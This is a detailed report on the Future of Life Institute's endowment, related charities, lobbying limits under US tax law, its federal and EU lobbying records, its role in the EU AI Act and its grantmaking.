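| A sponsoring charity's Form 990 | All the grants the sponsor made | Which account paid for each grant |

The audited accounts are the most useful of these, and they are in the German parliament's lobbying register, where few Americans would look. They also came out sooner than a tax return usually would. The auditors signed the 2025 accounts on June 16, 2026, less than six months after the year ended.

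Some gaps in the public record exist because the IRS withholds donors' names from the public copies of most charities' returns. FLI disclosed more than it had to when it named its main donor, Buterin.

The case against the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) is stronger. FLI reported $4.4 million in "expenditures for FLI activities" that year and said that the endowment had covered them. It described five grants, totaling $3.7 million, as a selection of those it had made, but did not mention the $162.6 million for Lightcone or the $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. The omission broke no rule that applies to annual reports, but the report was FLI's main account of the year to its supporters, who would not have learned from it that FLI had just transferred most of its wealth to other charities.

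Some facts, such as which organization pays Tegmark, are hard to find even for a thorough reader. FLI paid him $466,421 in 2022 and nothing in the next two years, according to ProPublica. A related organization paid him $457,840 in 2024, but a reader has to go through the other charities' tax returns to find out which one.

### FLI's case for the arrangement

The Future of Life Institute defends the endowment as a source of stability and independence. It refuses donations from Big Tech, from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence and from governments. Buterin's money lets it do so without shrinking, and it spent nothing on fundraising in 2025. The argument is strong because FLI asks governments to restrict some of the richest companies in the world, and it would be in a weak position if it had to raise $46 million a year from those companies' investors.

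But this is an argument for having a reserve, and FLI could have kept the reserve in its own accounts. Universities and hospitals often hold investments in a separate charity, partly so that a lawsuit against the main institution does not put them at risk. FLI does not give this or any other reason on its *Finances* page. A second charity would be a better check on bad decisions if different people ran it.

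A drawback of FLI's independence from donors is that very few people outside the group could make its directors change course by withholding money. Most charities have to worry that their supporters will stop giving if they dislike what the charity does, but Buterin cannot take his money back, and FLI's other donors gave less than 0.1 percent of its contributions in 2025.

FLI now discloses more about its spending. Its *Finances* page gives audited dollar amounts for 2025, whereas an earlier version gave unaudited percentages for 2024. The page also links to FLI's latest Form 990 and its entry in the EU register. FLI has become less specific about income, since the earlier version included the $85,000 figure and the current one gives no figure. Adding Lightcone's name, yearly payments and remaining assets to the page would resolve most of the secrecy objection, except for the question of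 who received the $180.9 million.

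## Lobbying in Washington: the legal limit and the record

US tax law limits how much FLI can spend on lobbying. Under the test that sets the limit in dollars, no charity can spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying without paying a tax, however rich it is. FLI's known payments to lobbying firms are well below that. But the legal definition of lobbying is narrow, so FLI can spend without limit on many other ways of influencing AI policy.

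### What counts as lobbying

Direct lobbying is communication with legislators or their staff that takes a view on specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying urges the public to contact legislators about such legislation. The IRS counts both introduced bills and specific proposals that a charity supports or opposes as "specific legislation," so the rules apply even if a charity's proposal isn't yet a bill.

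An FLI employee is lobbying if they ask a senator's aide for the senator's vote on a bill to ban superintelligent systems, or hand over a draft of the ban for the senator to sponsor. Telling the aide that such a system might escape human control is not lobbying. FLI's public appeals are harder to classify. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition in a sentence or two, without legislative text. The 2026 declaration asked for compulsory safety tests and criminal liability for executives, which look more like specific proposals.

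### How the limit works

Unless it chooses a different test, a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities. No statute sets the share that counts as substantial. In 1955 a federal appeals court ruled that less than 5 percent of a group's time and effort was not substantial, but the IRS has never adopted that threshold. A charity that loses its exemption this way also owes a tax of 5 percent of its lobbying spending for that year, according to the IRS. Managers who agreed to the spending can owe another 5 percent if they knew it would probably lead to the loss of the exemption.

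Section 501(h) of the tax code offers an alternative, the expenditure test, which replaces this judgment with arithmetic. Any charity other than a church or a private foundation can choose it by filing a short form, and the choice stays in effect until the charity revokes it. FLI is eligible because it is a supporting organization and not a private foundation. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page gives the ceiling for each level of yearly spending:

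| Charity's spending in the year | Lobbying ceiling |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

Grassroots lobbying may take up no more than a quarter of the ceiling (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so the most any charity can spend on it without paying the tax is $250,000.

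For 2023, the expenses in the Future of Life Institute's accounts add up to $16,314,556. The first $1.5 million gives a ceiling of $225,000. Five percent of the other $14,814,556 adds $740,728, for a total of $965,728. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Year | FLI's spending | Lobbying ceiling | Grassroots ceiling | Lobbying ceiling as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.28 million | $202,859 | $50,715 | 15.9% |
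| 2020 | $0.47 million | $93,762 | $23,440 | 20.0% |
| 2021 | $16.07 million | $953,289 | $238,322 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | $16.31 million | $965,728 | $241,432 | 5.9% |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 5.7% |
| 2025 | $46.19 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 2.2% |

These ceilings are approximate, because the law bases them on a charity's spending for its exempt purposes, which excludes costs such as managing investments. They also apply only if FLI has chosen the expenditure test. Charities report which test they use in Schedule C of Form 990, but the main figures that ProPublica takes from FLI's returns do not include that choice.

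A charity that exceeds the ceiling in one year pays a tax of 25 percent of the excess, but it loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150 percent of the combined ceilings. The Treasury's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the example of an organization that spent $420,000 on lobbying over four years, when its ceilings totaled $355,000. It went over in three of the four years, by $65,000 in all, so it would owe $16,250. It would keep its exemption because it spent less than $532,500, which is 150 percent of $355,000.

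If FLI's ceiling stayed at $1 million, it could spend $1.4 million on direct lobbying every year, pay $100,000 in tax each time and remain a charity.

### Why a larger fortune barely raises the ceiling

FLI spent nearly a hundred times as much in 2025 as in 2020, but its legal limit on lobbying was only about eleven times as high. Most of the increase in the limit came in 2021, when the gift arrived. Between 2023 and 2025, FLI's spending rose by 183 percent and its limit by less than 4 percent, because the limit stops rising once a charity spends $17 million a year.

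Buterin's gift raised the legal limit on FLI's lobbying spending. At FLI's average total spending of about $2.1 million a year between 2015 and 2019, the limit would have been roughly $256,000. The gift allowed total spending to reach $17 million a year, which roughly quadrupled the limit. A much smaller gift would have had the same effect for as long as it lasted.

FLI could not easily raise its limit on lobbying spending by having Lightcone or another related charity lobby as well. When one charity has enough votes on another's board to decide the other's position on legislation, the law treats the two as one organization with one limit, provided at least one of them has chosen the expenditure test.

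The fixed ceiling weakens one version of the size objection, the fear that half a billion dollars could buy half a billion dollars' worth of lobbying, but only if FLI chose the expenditure test. Under the "substantial part" test, its limit would probably grow with its budget. Five percent of its 2025 spending was $2.3 million, more than twice the fixed ceiling, so a very large charity that wants to lobby heavily may prefer the vaguer test despite the risk. Schedule C is therefore the most useful missing document for judging how far the law limits FLI's lobbying.

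### What the ceiling leaves out

A charity can publish research that reaches a conclusion about a bill without counting the cost as lobbying. The research must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and it must not urge them to contact legislators. General public education doesn't count either, so FLI can explain the dangers of superintelligence to an audience of any size without the ceiling applying, unless it links the message to specific legislation.

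FLI's appeals to the public come close to grassroots lobbying. On its *Protect what's human* page, the institute tells visitors that large technology companies are racing to build uncontrollable AI that will replace people, and invites them to "take action" and sign up for alerts. A general warning like this is not lobbying, but an alert asking subscribers to call their senators about a particular bill would be, and its cost would count toward the $250,000 limit on grassroots lobbying.

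Advice to government agencies also doesn't count toward the ceiling unless it concerns legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *Our work* page describes its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan, which included ways to protect the presidency from a loss of control over AI. The plan set policy for the executive branch and was not a bill, so FLI could spend any amount advising the White House on it. The final plan, published in July 2025, called for faster AI development and lighter regulation, so FLI had little visible effect on its overall direction.

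There is a good case for such a narrow definition. Governments need outside expertise, and a charity that studies a danger should be able to warn officials about it without first checking its lobbying budget. If every report that might affect a vote counted as lobbying, many universities and medical charities would also struggle to stay within the legal limit. The case against it is that an organization can influence a vote without mentioning the bill. A charity with $46 million a year can fund the research that legislators read, the groups that advise them and the advertising that their voters see.

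Congress set the $1 million ceiling in 1976, when few charities had that much to spend on one cause, and has never adjusted it for inflation.

A separate organization with a different tax status can avoid the ceiling. The Congressional Research Service (2010) explains that social welfare organizations, known as 501(c)(4)s after their section of the tax code, can lobby without limit. They can also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not their primary activity. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) notes that 501(c)(3) charities can't take part in campaigns at all. However, donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts.

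FLI could not avoid the limit on its lobbying by moving Buterin's money into a 501(c)(4) organization. If a charity gives unrestricted money to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies, it generally has to count the grant as its own lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spends on lobbying. It can fund the recipient's research or education if it restricts the grant to that work. Unlimited lobbying would require new money from donors willing to give up the tax deduction.

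### Future of Life Action and Research

The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2025 list Future of Life Action and Research among the nonprofits on whose boards Aguirre sits. The name suggests lobbying, since advocacy groups often use "Action" in the name of a 501(c)(4) arm. But the accounts describe the organization only as a "not-for-profit," which could equally mean a charity, and do not explain what it does, so they do not establish that it is FLI's lobbying arm.

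It is probably new, since it was not among the seven related organizations Lightcone reported for 2022. It also seems to have been small at the end of 2025, when it owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs, while the Future of Life Foundation owed nearly $1 million. A group that relied on FLI's staff for a busy lobbying campaign would probably have owed more, although it could have had its own employees or paid its earlier bills. Its tax return would show its status, and any firm it hired to lobby Congress would have to name it as a client.

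### FLI's federal lobbying, year by year

Lobbyists in Washington report to Congress under a different law, which defines lobbying differently from tax law. Their reports cover some contacts with executive officials that don't count toward the tax ceiling, and omit grassroots campaigns and work on state legislation, which do count. Comparing the reported fees with FLI's tax ceiling is therefore only a rough check. The reports name bills and issues but do not have to give the client's position.

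ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills from an early engagement. Five were spending bills, mostly for the Commerce and Justice departments and science agencies. The other three were versions of the legislation on innovation and competition with China that Congress debated in 2021 and 2022. One of these became the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized chip factories and authorized more money for research. It is listed as the Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022, a misleading title because it refers to only a small part of the bill.

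These bills fit InfluenceWatch's report that FLI lobbied for more federal spending on AI safety research and for a stronger AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the spending bills set its budget.

FLI's lobbyists were also well suited to this work. Liz Albertine had been chief of staff to Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2021 and 2022. Tony Samp had advised Martin Heinrich, a founder of the Senate's AI caucus. Heinrich later helped Schumer organize the 2023 forums at which FLI presented its views. Samp's connection may have helped FLI get invited, but the pause letter FLI had published only seven months earlier is enough to explain the invitation.

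The oldest bill on the list became law in December 2020. FLI had therefore hired the lobbyists before Buterin's gift arrived in May 2021, unless they were reporting on a bill that Congress had already passed. So the gift probably did not start FLI's lobbying in Washington, though it paid for a longer and broader effort.

Lobbyists for a later engagement registered under a much vaguer description, which ProPublica gives as "advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues." Congress.wiki, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, lists two of them, Callie Fuselier and Matthew Cutts, as members of FLI's team from the law firm Dentons. Dentons was probably working for FLI by the third quarter of 2024. In February 2026 a second firm, BG Advocacy of Los Angeles, registered FLI as a client.

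The dates of the bills and reports give this approximate record:

| Year | Bills or subject | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Federal spending for 2021 | Samp's team, probably |
| 2021 | Commerce, justice and science spending for 2022; innovation and competition bills | Samp's team |
| 2022 | House and Senate bills on commerce, justice and science spending for 2023; CHIPS and Science Act | Samp's team |
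| 2023 | Senate bill on commerce, justice and science spending for 2024 | Samp's team |
| 2024 | AI policy | Dentons, probably |
| 2025 | AI policy and related science and technology | Dentons |
| 2026, to March | AI policy and related science and technology | Dentons; BG Advocacy from February |

Nearly all the bills on record are about funding for research and industry. None would have paused AI development or restricted open-source models, the proposal that drew criticism in 2024. This is only weak evidence that FLI did not lobby for such measures. A lobbyist can discuss a policy with congressional staff before any bill exists, and the phrase "AI policy issues" is broad enough that it could include these measures.

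### How much FLI paid its lobbyists

Congress.wiki puts Dentons' fees at about $450,000 through March 2026. It lists five quarterly reports, apparently from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If those five account for the whole sum, Dentons received an average of $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 a year. If the total includes earlier reports, the average was lower.

At $90,000 a quarter, Dentons's fees would have used up nearly all of FLI's 2020 ceiling in three months. At the same rate in 2025, they would have come to $360,000, or 36 percent of the $1 million ceiling and 0.8 percent of FLI's total spending. FLI spent about sixteen times that amount on marketing and communications that year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington firms received almost $130 million for AI-related lobbying in 2025. Dentons's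 fees from FLI would have been about 0.3 percent of that total.

Lobbyists report their fees to the nearest $10,000, so rounding could make a total of five reports wrong by at most $25,000. The more serious problem is that the total excludes BG Advocacy's fees, the cost of FLI's own policy staff and anything after March 2026, although firms have since had to report on two more quarters. ProPublica notes that under the rules in force around 2024, lobbyists did not have to disclose fees below $3,000 a quarter. The threshold was higher for organizations with their own lobbyists. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register.

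FLI would have had to spend another $640,000 on lobbying in 2025 to reach its legal limit. An organization with a $5.0 million payroll could spend that much, but nothing in the disclosures suggests that FLI came close to the limit.

### What FLI achieved in Washington and Florida

It is hard to credit FLI with any federal law. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, but chip manufacturers, universities and many other groups wanted it too, and most of them had much more at stake than FLI. Congress has to pass spending bills every year whether or not FLI asks. Better evidence of its influence would be a sentence that FLI drafted and Congress adopted, or a sponsor who said that FLI had changed their mind. Schumer's invitation shows that FLI had access to senators, but not that it persuaded them.

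The policy result most clearly attributable to FLI is in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. Both were a response to AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a user's friend or romantic partner.

This work concerns people whom existing products may already have hurt, and has little to do with superintelligence. Critics of the 2023 pause letter accused FLI of neglecting this kind of harm. The tax limit on lobbying does not apply to the work, because writing a curriculum with state agencies is not an attempt to influence legislation. FLI could therefore spend any amount of Buterin's money on similar partnerships in other states.

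The direct effects are modest. A counselor who has taken the training may recognize sooner that a chatbot is making someone's crisis worse, but neither the curriculum nor the form restricts what AI companies can sell. The form could matter more in the long run if enough people use it, because legislators who want to regulate AI companions could then cite reports from their own constituents.

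## Lobbying in Brussels and the EU AI Act

FLI did its most detailed legislative work in Europe. From 2021 to 2024 the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. FLI campaigned throughout for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different jobs, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The final Act does cover these systems, but FLI had many allies, and its Brussels office cost very little compared with Buterin's gift.

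### What the EU register can and cannot show

The EU relies on disclosure to keep lobbying in check, mainly through its Transparency Register. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, Kergueno (2026) counted more than 17,000 organizations on it. Each one fills in its own entry, including how many people lobby for it and which laws they track. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a guide for journalists, describes the register as voluntary and its sanctions as weak. One think tank, MCC Brussels, operated in the city without registering.

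Since September 20, 2021, organizations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to state a lobbying budget, according to *The Future Society* (2024) by LobbyFacts, a site that republishes the register's data. They still have to name their major funders, so readers can find out who funds a charity like FLI, but not how much of the money goes to lobbying unless the charity volunteers the figure.

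The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, publishes its own record of meetings with lobbyists. During the AI Act negotiations, this record covered only commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of departments, so it would not show any meetings FLI had with more junior officials working on the text. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission extended the disclosure requirement from 400 officials to about 1,500 in early 2025, after the Act had passed.

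### FLI's Brussels office and its cost

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined FLI in May 2021 to lead its European work. Buterin gave away his tokens that month, so FLI had probably started recruiting before it knew about the gift. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk wrote on the EA Forum that they were FLI's whole EU team and were hiring a third person. They were already talking to the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others.

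The office has grown slightly since. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, an automated check of FLI's register entry from March 2026, found six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. An apparently older record listed five lobbyists, equivalent to 2.5 posts. The check also quotes a note in which FLI put its annual spending on EU advocacy at €446,619, including salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy.

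Longterm Wiki assigns this sum to 2024. The year is less certain than the amount, because FLI gave the figure in a free-text note that it could have carried over from an earlier entry. If 2024 is right, the office cost about $480,000, a little under 3 percent of FLI's spending that year. That is less than a quarter of FLI's typical annual budget before the gift, so FLI could have afforded a similar office then, though it would have had to give up a good deal of other spending.

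Some of this spending probably counts toward the US limit on FLI's lobbying, because the IRS treats foreign laws as legislation too. If all of it counted, it and a year of Dentons's Washington fees at the 2025 rate would total about $840,000, much closer to the $1 million ceiling than the Washington fees alone. The true total is probably lower, because not all policy work counts as lobbying.

### Germany's register

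FLI's entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register dates from January 2022, when Germany made registration compulsory for most lobbyists. The register requires organizations to name anyone who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their total donations. FLI's entry for 2025 therefore names Lightcone, describes its gift as unrestricted, and links to the audited accounts. It is far more informative about funding than FLI's EU entry for 2023, which left out Lightcone's payments.

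The German entry is much less helpful on lobbying itself. It names Brakel, Tegmark and Anna Hehir as people who lobby for FLI, and mentions events and direct meetings with members of parliament. Yet for 2025 FLI declared spending of €0 and 0.00 full-time posts, possibly because it thought the time they spent on German politicians was too small to count.

The German Bundestag's lobby register also records what FLI wanted from the AI Act. In the register's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), FLI said it aimed to have general-purpose models regulated. In June 2025, after the Act had passed, the register recorded that FLI wanted independent testing included in the code that explains how developers can comply. By June 2026, the only specific measure FLI listed was a treaty on autonomous weapons.

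### What the first draft left out

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few uses, placed heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. The "intended purpose" that a system's provider declared determined which rules applied.

Regulating software by its purpose works for a program that only sorts job applications. A large language model has no single purpose, so its developer might have no obligations under the Act, while a small company that turned the model into a hiring tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The small company would then be responsible for a model it had not built and could not fully inspect.

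FLI objected in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021). *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a set of reading notes from AI Digital Ethics Utrecht, reports that FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, but argues that nobody could do so because such systems have endless possible uses. FLI also proposed letting a new European AI board change the Act "on its own and without restrictions." A second reader considered this power risky in AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*.

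An EU law normally needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate. Governments take turns holding the Council's presidency, which drafts the compromises. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency, proposed a new Article 52a that would keep general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that France, which held the presidency next, deleted this language six months later and brought general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses under the Act.

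### What FLI proposed in between

FLI published its own amendments in March 2022, in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). It proposed three new articles:

- Article 4a would make developers meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and meet its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
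- Article 4b would require an assessment before release, with the involvement of a "notified body," an outside organization that governments authorize to check products.
- Article 4c would treat the original developer as the responsible provider unless another company had changed the system substantially or put its own name on it, in which case that company would also be responsible.

FLI argued for these articles on the grounds that a few models underlie hundreds of applications, so a flaw in one model can spread to every application built on it. Its example was a bias against Muslims that researchers had found in a general-purpose system. The same bias might then appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. FLI argued that the developer is best placed to find such a flaw, and that assessing the model once costs less than assessing hundreds of applications separately. It added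 that most of these developers were large American or Chinese companies, whereas many of the businesses using their models were small and European.

This was a shrewd argument in Brussels because it presented regulation as protection for European business. Its weakness was that a developer can test a model's general accuracy but cannot know how well it will perform in a hospital the developer knows nothing about. FLI's amendments partly allowed for this by requiring only reasonable foresight and by dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that adapted their models.

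On March 21, 2022, Tegmark made the case to a parliamentary hearing by video link. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that several other witnesses agreed with him. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organization, compared general-purpose systems to chemicals, whose makers are responsible for them even if they don't know every use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it made sense to test such systems at the source. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible."

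FLI then held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor. France circulated its text in May. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced it under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and reported that the text required developers to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain a risk management system.

### The opposition and the final bargain

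Large technology companies fought against including general-purpose AI in the Act, in what Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes as a "fierce" lobbying offensive. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is hardly neutral, but it had no connection to FLI's argument about extinction. It noted in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the Council's formal position in late 2022 applied some of the high-risk requirements to these systems and left the hardest questions for the Commission to settle later.

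By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the subject was no longer obscure. Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models," the large models on which companies build other products. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked for the same duties to cover all general-purpose systems. They feared that developers would otherwise avoid the stricter category by stopping European companies from building on their models. They also asked for "know-your-customer" checks, under which a developer would find out how its business customers were using a model and cut off access if necessary.

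In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had reversed the position that FLI had celebrated eighteen months earlier. FLI responded with a public campaign, *Save the EU AI Act*, against what it called corporate attempts to weaken the law. Negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding rules but gave FLI only part of what it had asked for:

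| FLI's request | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of all general-purpose AI | Basic duties for most models, heavier ones for models with "systemic risk" |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | Developers are responsible for their own evaluations |
| Know-your-customer checks | No such duty |
| No exemption for developers that forbid high-risk uses | Duties apply whatever uses the developer forbids |
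| Full coverage of open-source systems | Open models escape some duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| A new EU agency called the AI Office | An AI Office within the Commission |

The basic duties require developers to document how they built a model, tell companies that use it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

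FLI did better on a second request, to widen the ban on manipulative AI. The first draft banned only "subliminal" techniques, which Brakel thought left large loopholes. The final ban also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies to AI that distorts someone's behavior even if nobody intended that. FLI had warned against requiring proof of intent. It had also asked for protection against harm to society as a whole, but on that point the ban mentions only harm to groups of people.

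### Where the duties stand in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2, 2026. FLI's newsletter of September 1, 2026 listed "EU enforces the AI Act" among its topics, but that headline is weak evidence that the Commission has penalized anyone.

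In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter asks them to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, so FLI got a weaker form of the outside testing that the Act had left out. Industry also lobbied over the code. Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large companies succeeded in weakening it, and reports that Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

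In April 2026 governments and Parliament were negotiating amendments to the Act. A negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026) addressed whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise an AI system when the same company makes the underlying model. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that national governments favored giving the Office inspection powers similar to those in competition cases, with access to companies' premises, staff and data. A duty to test a model for serious dangers does little good if nobody can check the results. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) had already questioned whether the EU could enforce the rules.

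### How much of this was FLI's doing

FLI's papers, Tegmark's testimony, the workshop and the change in the Council's text are all on record, but FLI's role in causing the change is an inference. The best evidence for it is the order of events. FLI asked for the change and talked to the French government, and France made a large part of the change within two months of FLI publishing its amendments. The Council was therefore discussing rules for general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT came out.

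The similar wording is limited evidence that FLI influenced the French text. FLI's definition of a general-purpose system closely matches France's, but both repeat a list of examples from Slovenia's proposal, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes. FLI also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of its definition. Both FLI and France numbered their new articles 4a to 4c, but in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) FLI mentioned that France was considering moving the existing article to 4a, so FLI may have been following the French plan.

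Many others wanted the same result. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act* had more than 50 signatories and came from researchers including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of FLI's pause letter. ChatGPT would probably have forced the EU to deal with these systems even if FLI had never opened an office. FLI's most likely contribution was getting the issue into the Council's text early, with usable wording. It had less success with its more distinctive demands. Its demand for know-your-customer checks failed even though, according to FLI, Microsoft had proposed a version of them and OpenAI supported them.

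People who dealt with FLI thought it was effective. NEWS.am, summarizing a Politico article from November 2022, reported that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, called FLI's team of three "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he found them "a bit too worried about technology." Zenner was judging an ally, since Voss had backed similar changes, but he also worked on the Act every day.

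Such a small team does not fit easily with the idea that FLI bought influence over the law. Industry also had far more access. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that companies and their associations accounted for 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI and 66 percent of those held by members of Parliament.

### The Future Society

Besides running its own EU policy office, FLI funds The Future Society, a Boston charity that works on AI governance and has been on the EU register since 2018. For 2023, LobbyFacts lists a grant of €365,000 from FLI, about 18 percent of The Future Society's €1.99 million budget. The grant was more than four-fifths of the amount FLI reported spending on its own EU advocacy.

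The Future Society declared four lobbyists working the equivalent of two full-time posts. Five of its listed meetings with senior Commission staff were about the AI Act. Three took place in October and November 2023, as negotiations neared their end, and the other two were about implementing the Act.

Not all of this should be treated as FLI's lobbying. The Future Society says it represents only its own interests, and another donor gave it €750,000, twice as much as FLI did. The register does not show whether FLI's grant paid for those meetings or for unrelated research. The charity also received €377,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where FLI and Lightcone have placed money. Some of that could also be Buterin's, but the entry doesn't list who recommended the grant.

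### Did remote dangers crowd out present ones?

FLI drew mockery as soon as it arrived in Brussels. Biometric Update's *Threat of AI taking over hasn’t gone anywhere* described it as a think tank devoted to stopping machines from becoming self-aware and wiping out humanity. A more serious complaint, which NEWS.am also reported, was that worrying about unlikely catastrophes could distract lawmakers from more pressing problems.

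AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, develops this complaint in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It argues that politicians working on the AI Act were dealing with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that their rules threatened AI companies' profits. By talking about future catastrophes, the group says, the companies' executives could make existing harms seem minor and portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology. Its example is the pause letter, which Musk and other executives signed without stopping their own work.

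This describes the executives better than it describes FLI, which wrote the letter but sells no AI and was asking for binding rules that large developers opposed. FLI's European papers also relied heavily on present harms, including biased language models, invented answers and leaks of personal data. In 2022, AlgorithmWatch and FLI had both wanted more transparency about the purpose and logic of AI systems.

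Still, lawmakers' time is limited, and general-purpose models took up much of the last few weeks of negotiation. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit survived, but in November 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models were already in force, the Commission proposed postponing them. Its reason, to give companies and standards bodies more time to prepare, had little to do with FLI. But for someone rejected for a job by a biased program, the delay matters more than anything FLI won in Brussels.

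## Grants, advertising and public campaigns

FLI spent $32.5 million on grants and marketing in 2025, about ninety times the $360,000 or so that Dentons seems to have charged it for lobbying in Washington that year. Very little of this would appear in a lobbying disclosure, because most public education doesn't legally count as lobbying, and a charity generally doesn't have to count a grant to another charity as lobbying unless it sets the money aside for that purpose. Some of the grants are unrelated to AI policy, so the comparison overstates FLI's spending on influence, but even a small part of the total would exceed the lobbying fees.

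### Spending by category

The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts for 2023 and 2024, and its accounts for 2025, show this spending in millions of dollars:

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 9.20 | 7.26 | 26.72 |
| Marketing and communications | 0.96 | 1.86 | 5.79 |
| Payroll | 2.59 | 3.56 | 5.02 |
| Legal and professional | 1.90 | 2.03 | 4.37 |
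| Contracts and awards | 0.66 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Everything else | 1.01 | 1.49 | 2.29 |
| Total | 16.32 | 17.40 | 46.19 |

The accounts don't list lobbying separately. Legal and professional costs probably include lobbyists' fees, and payroll probably includes the salaries of FLI's policy staff.

The 2023 grants figure overstates FLI's giving to unrelated recipients, who received about $2.7 million. Another $6.5 million or so went to Lightcone, the related charity that holds much of Buterin's gift. The 2025 accounts list FLI's dealings with related organizations and include no grants to them, so FLI's giving to others seems to have grown about tenfold in two years.

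The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had earlier reported $9.86 million in grants for 2023. The difference between that figure and the later one matches the $0.66 million listed as contracts and awards in the later accounts, so FLI probably moved those payments to a separate category.

### What the grants pay for

FLI made 12 grants to US organizations in 2024, worth $6.29 million in all, according to Grantable and Kindora, which both take their lists from its tax returns. A rough sorting by purpose gives:

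| Purpose | Amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects, through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project, research on nuclear war |
| AI policy and governance | $2,405,000 | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Federation of American Scientists |
| Consequences of nuclear war | $619,861 | University researchers, through CAF America |
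| Technical AI safety research | $365,000 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Storytelling and education | $257,000 | Foresight Institute |
| Biodiversity | $169,000 | Wise Ancestors |

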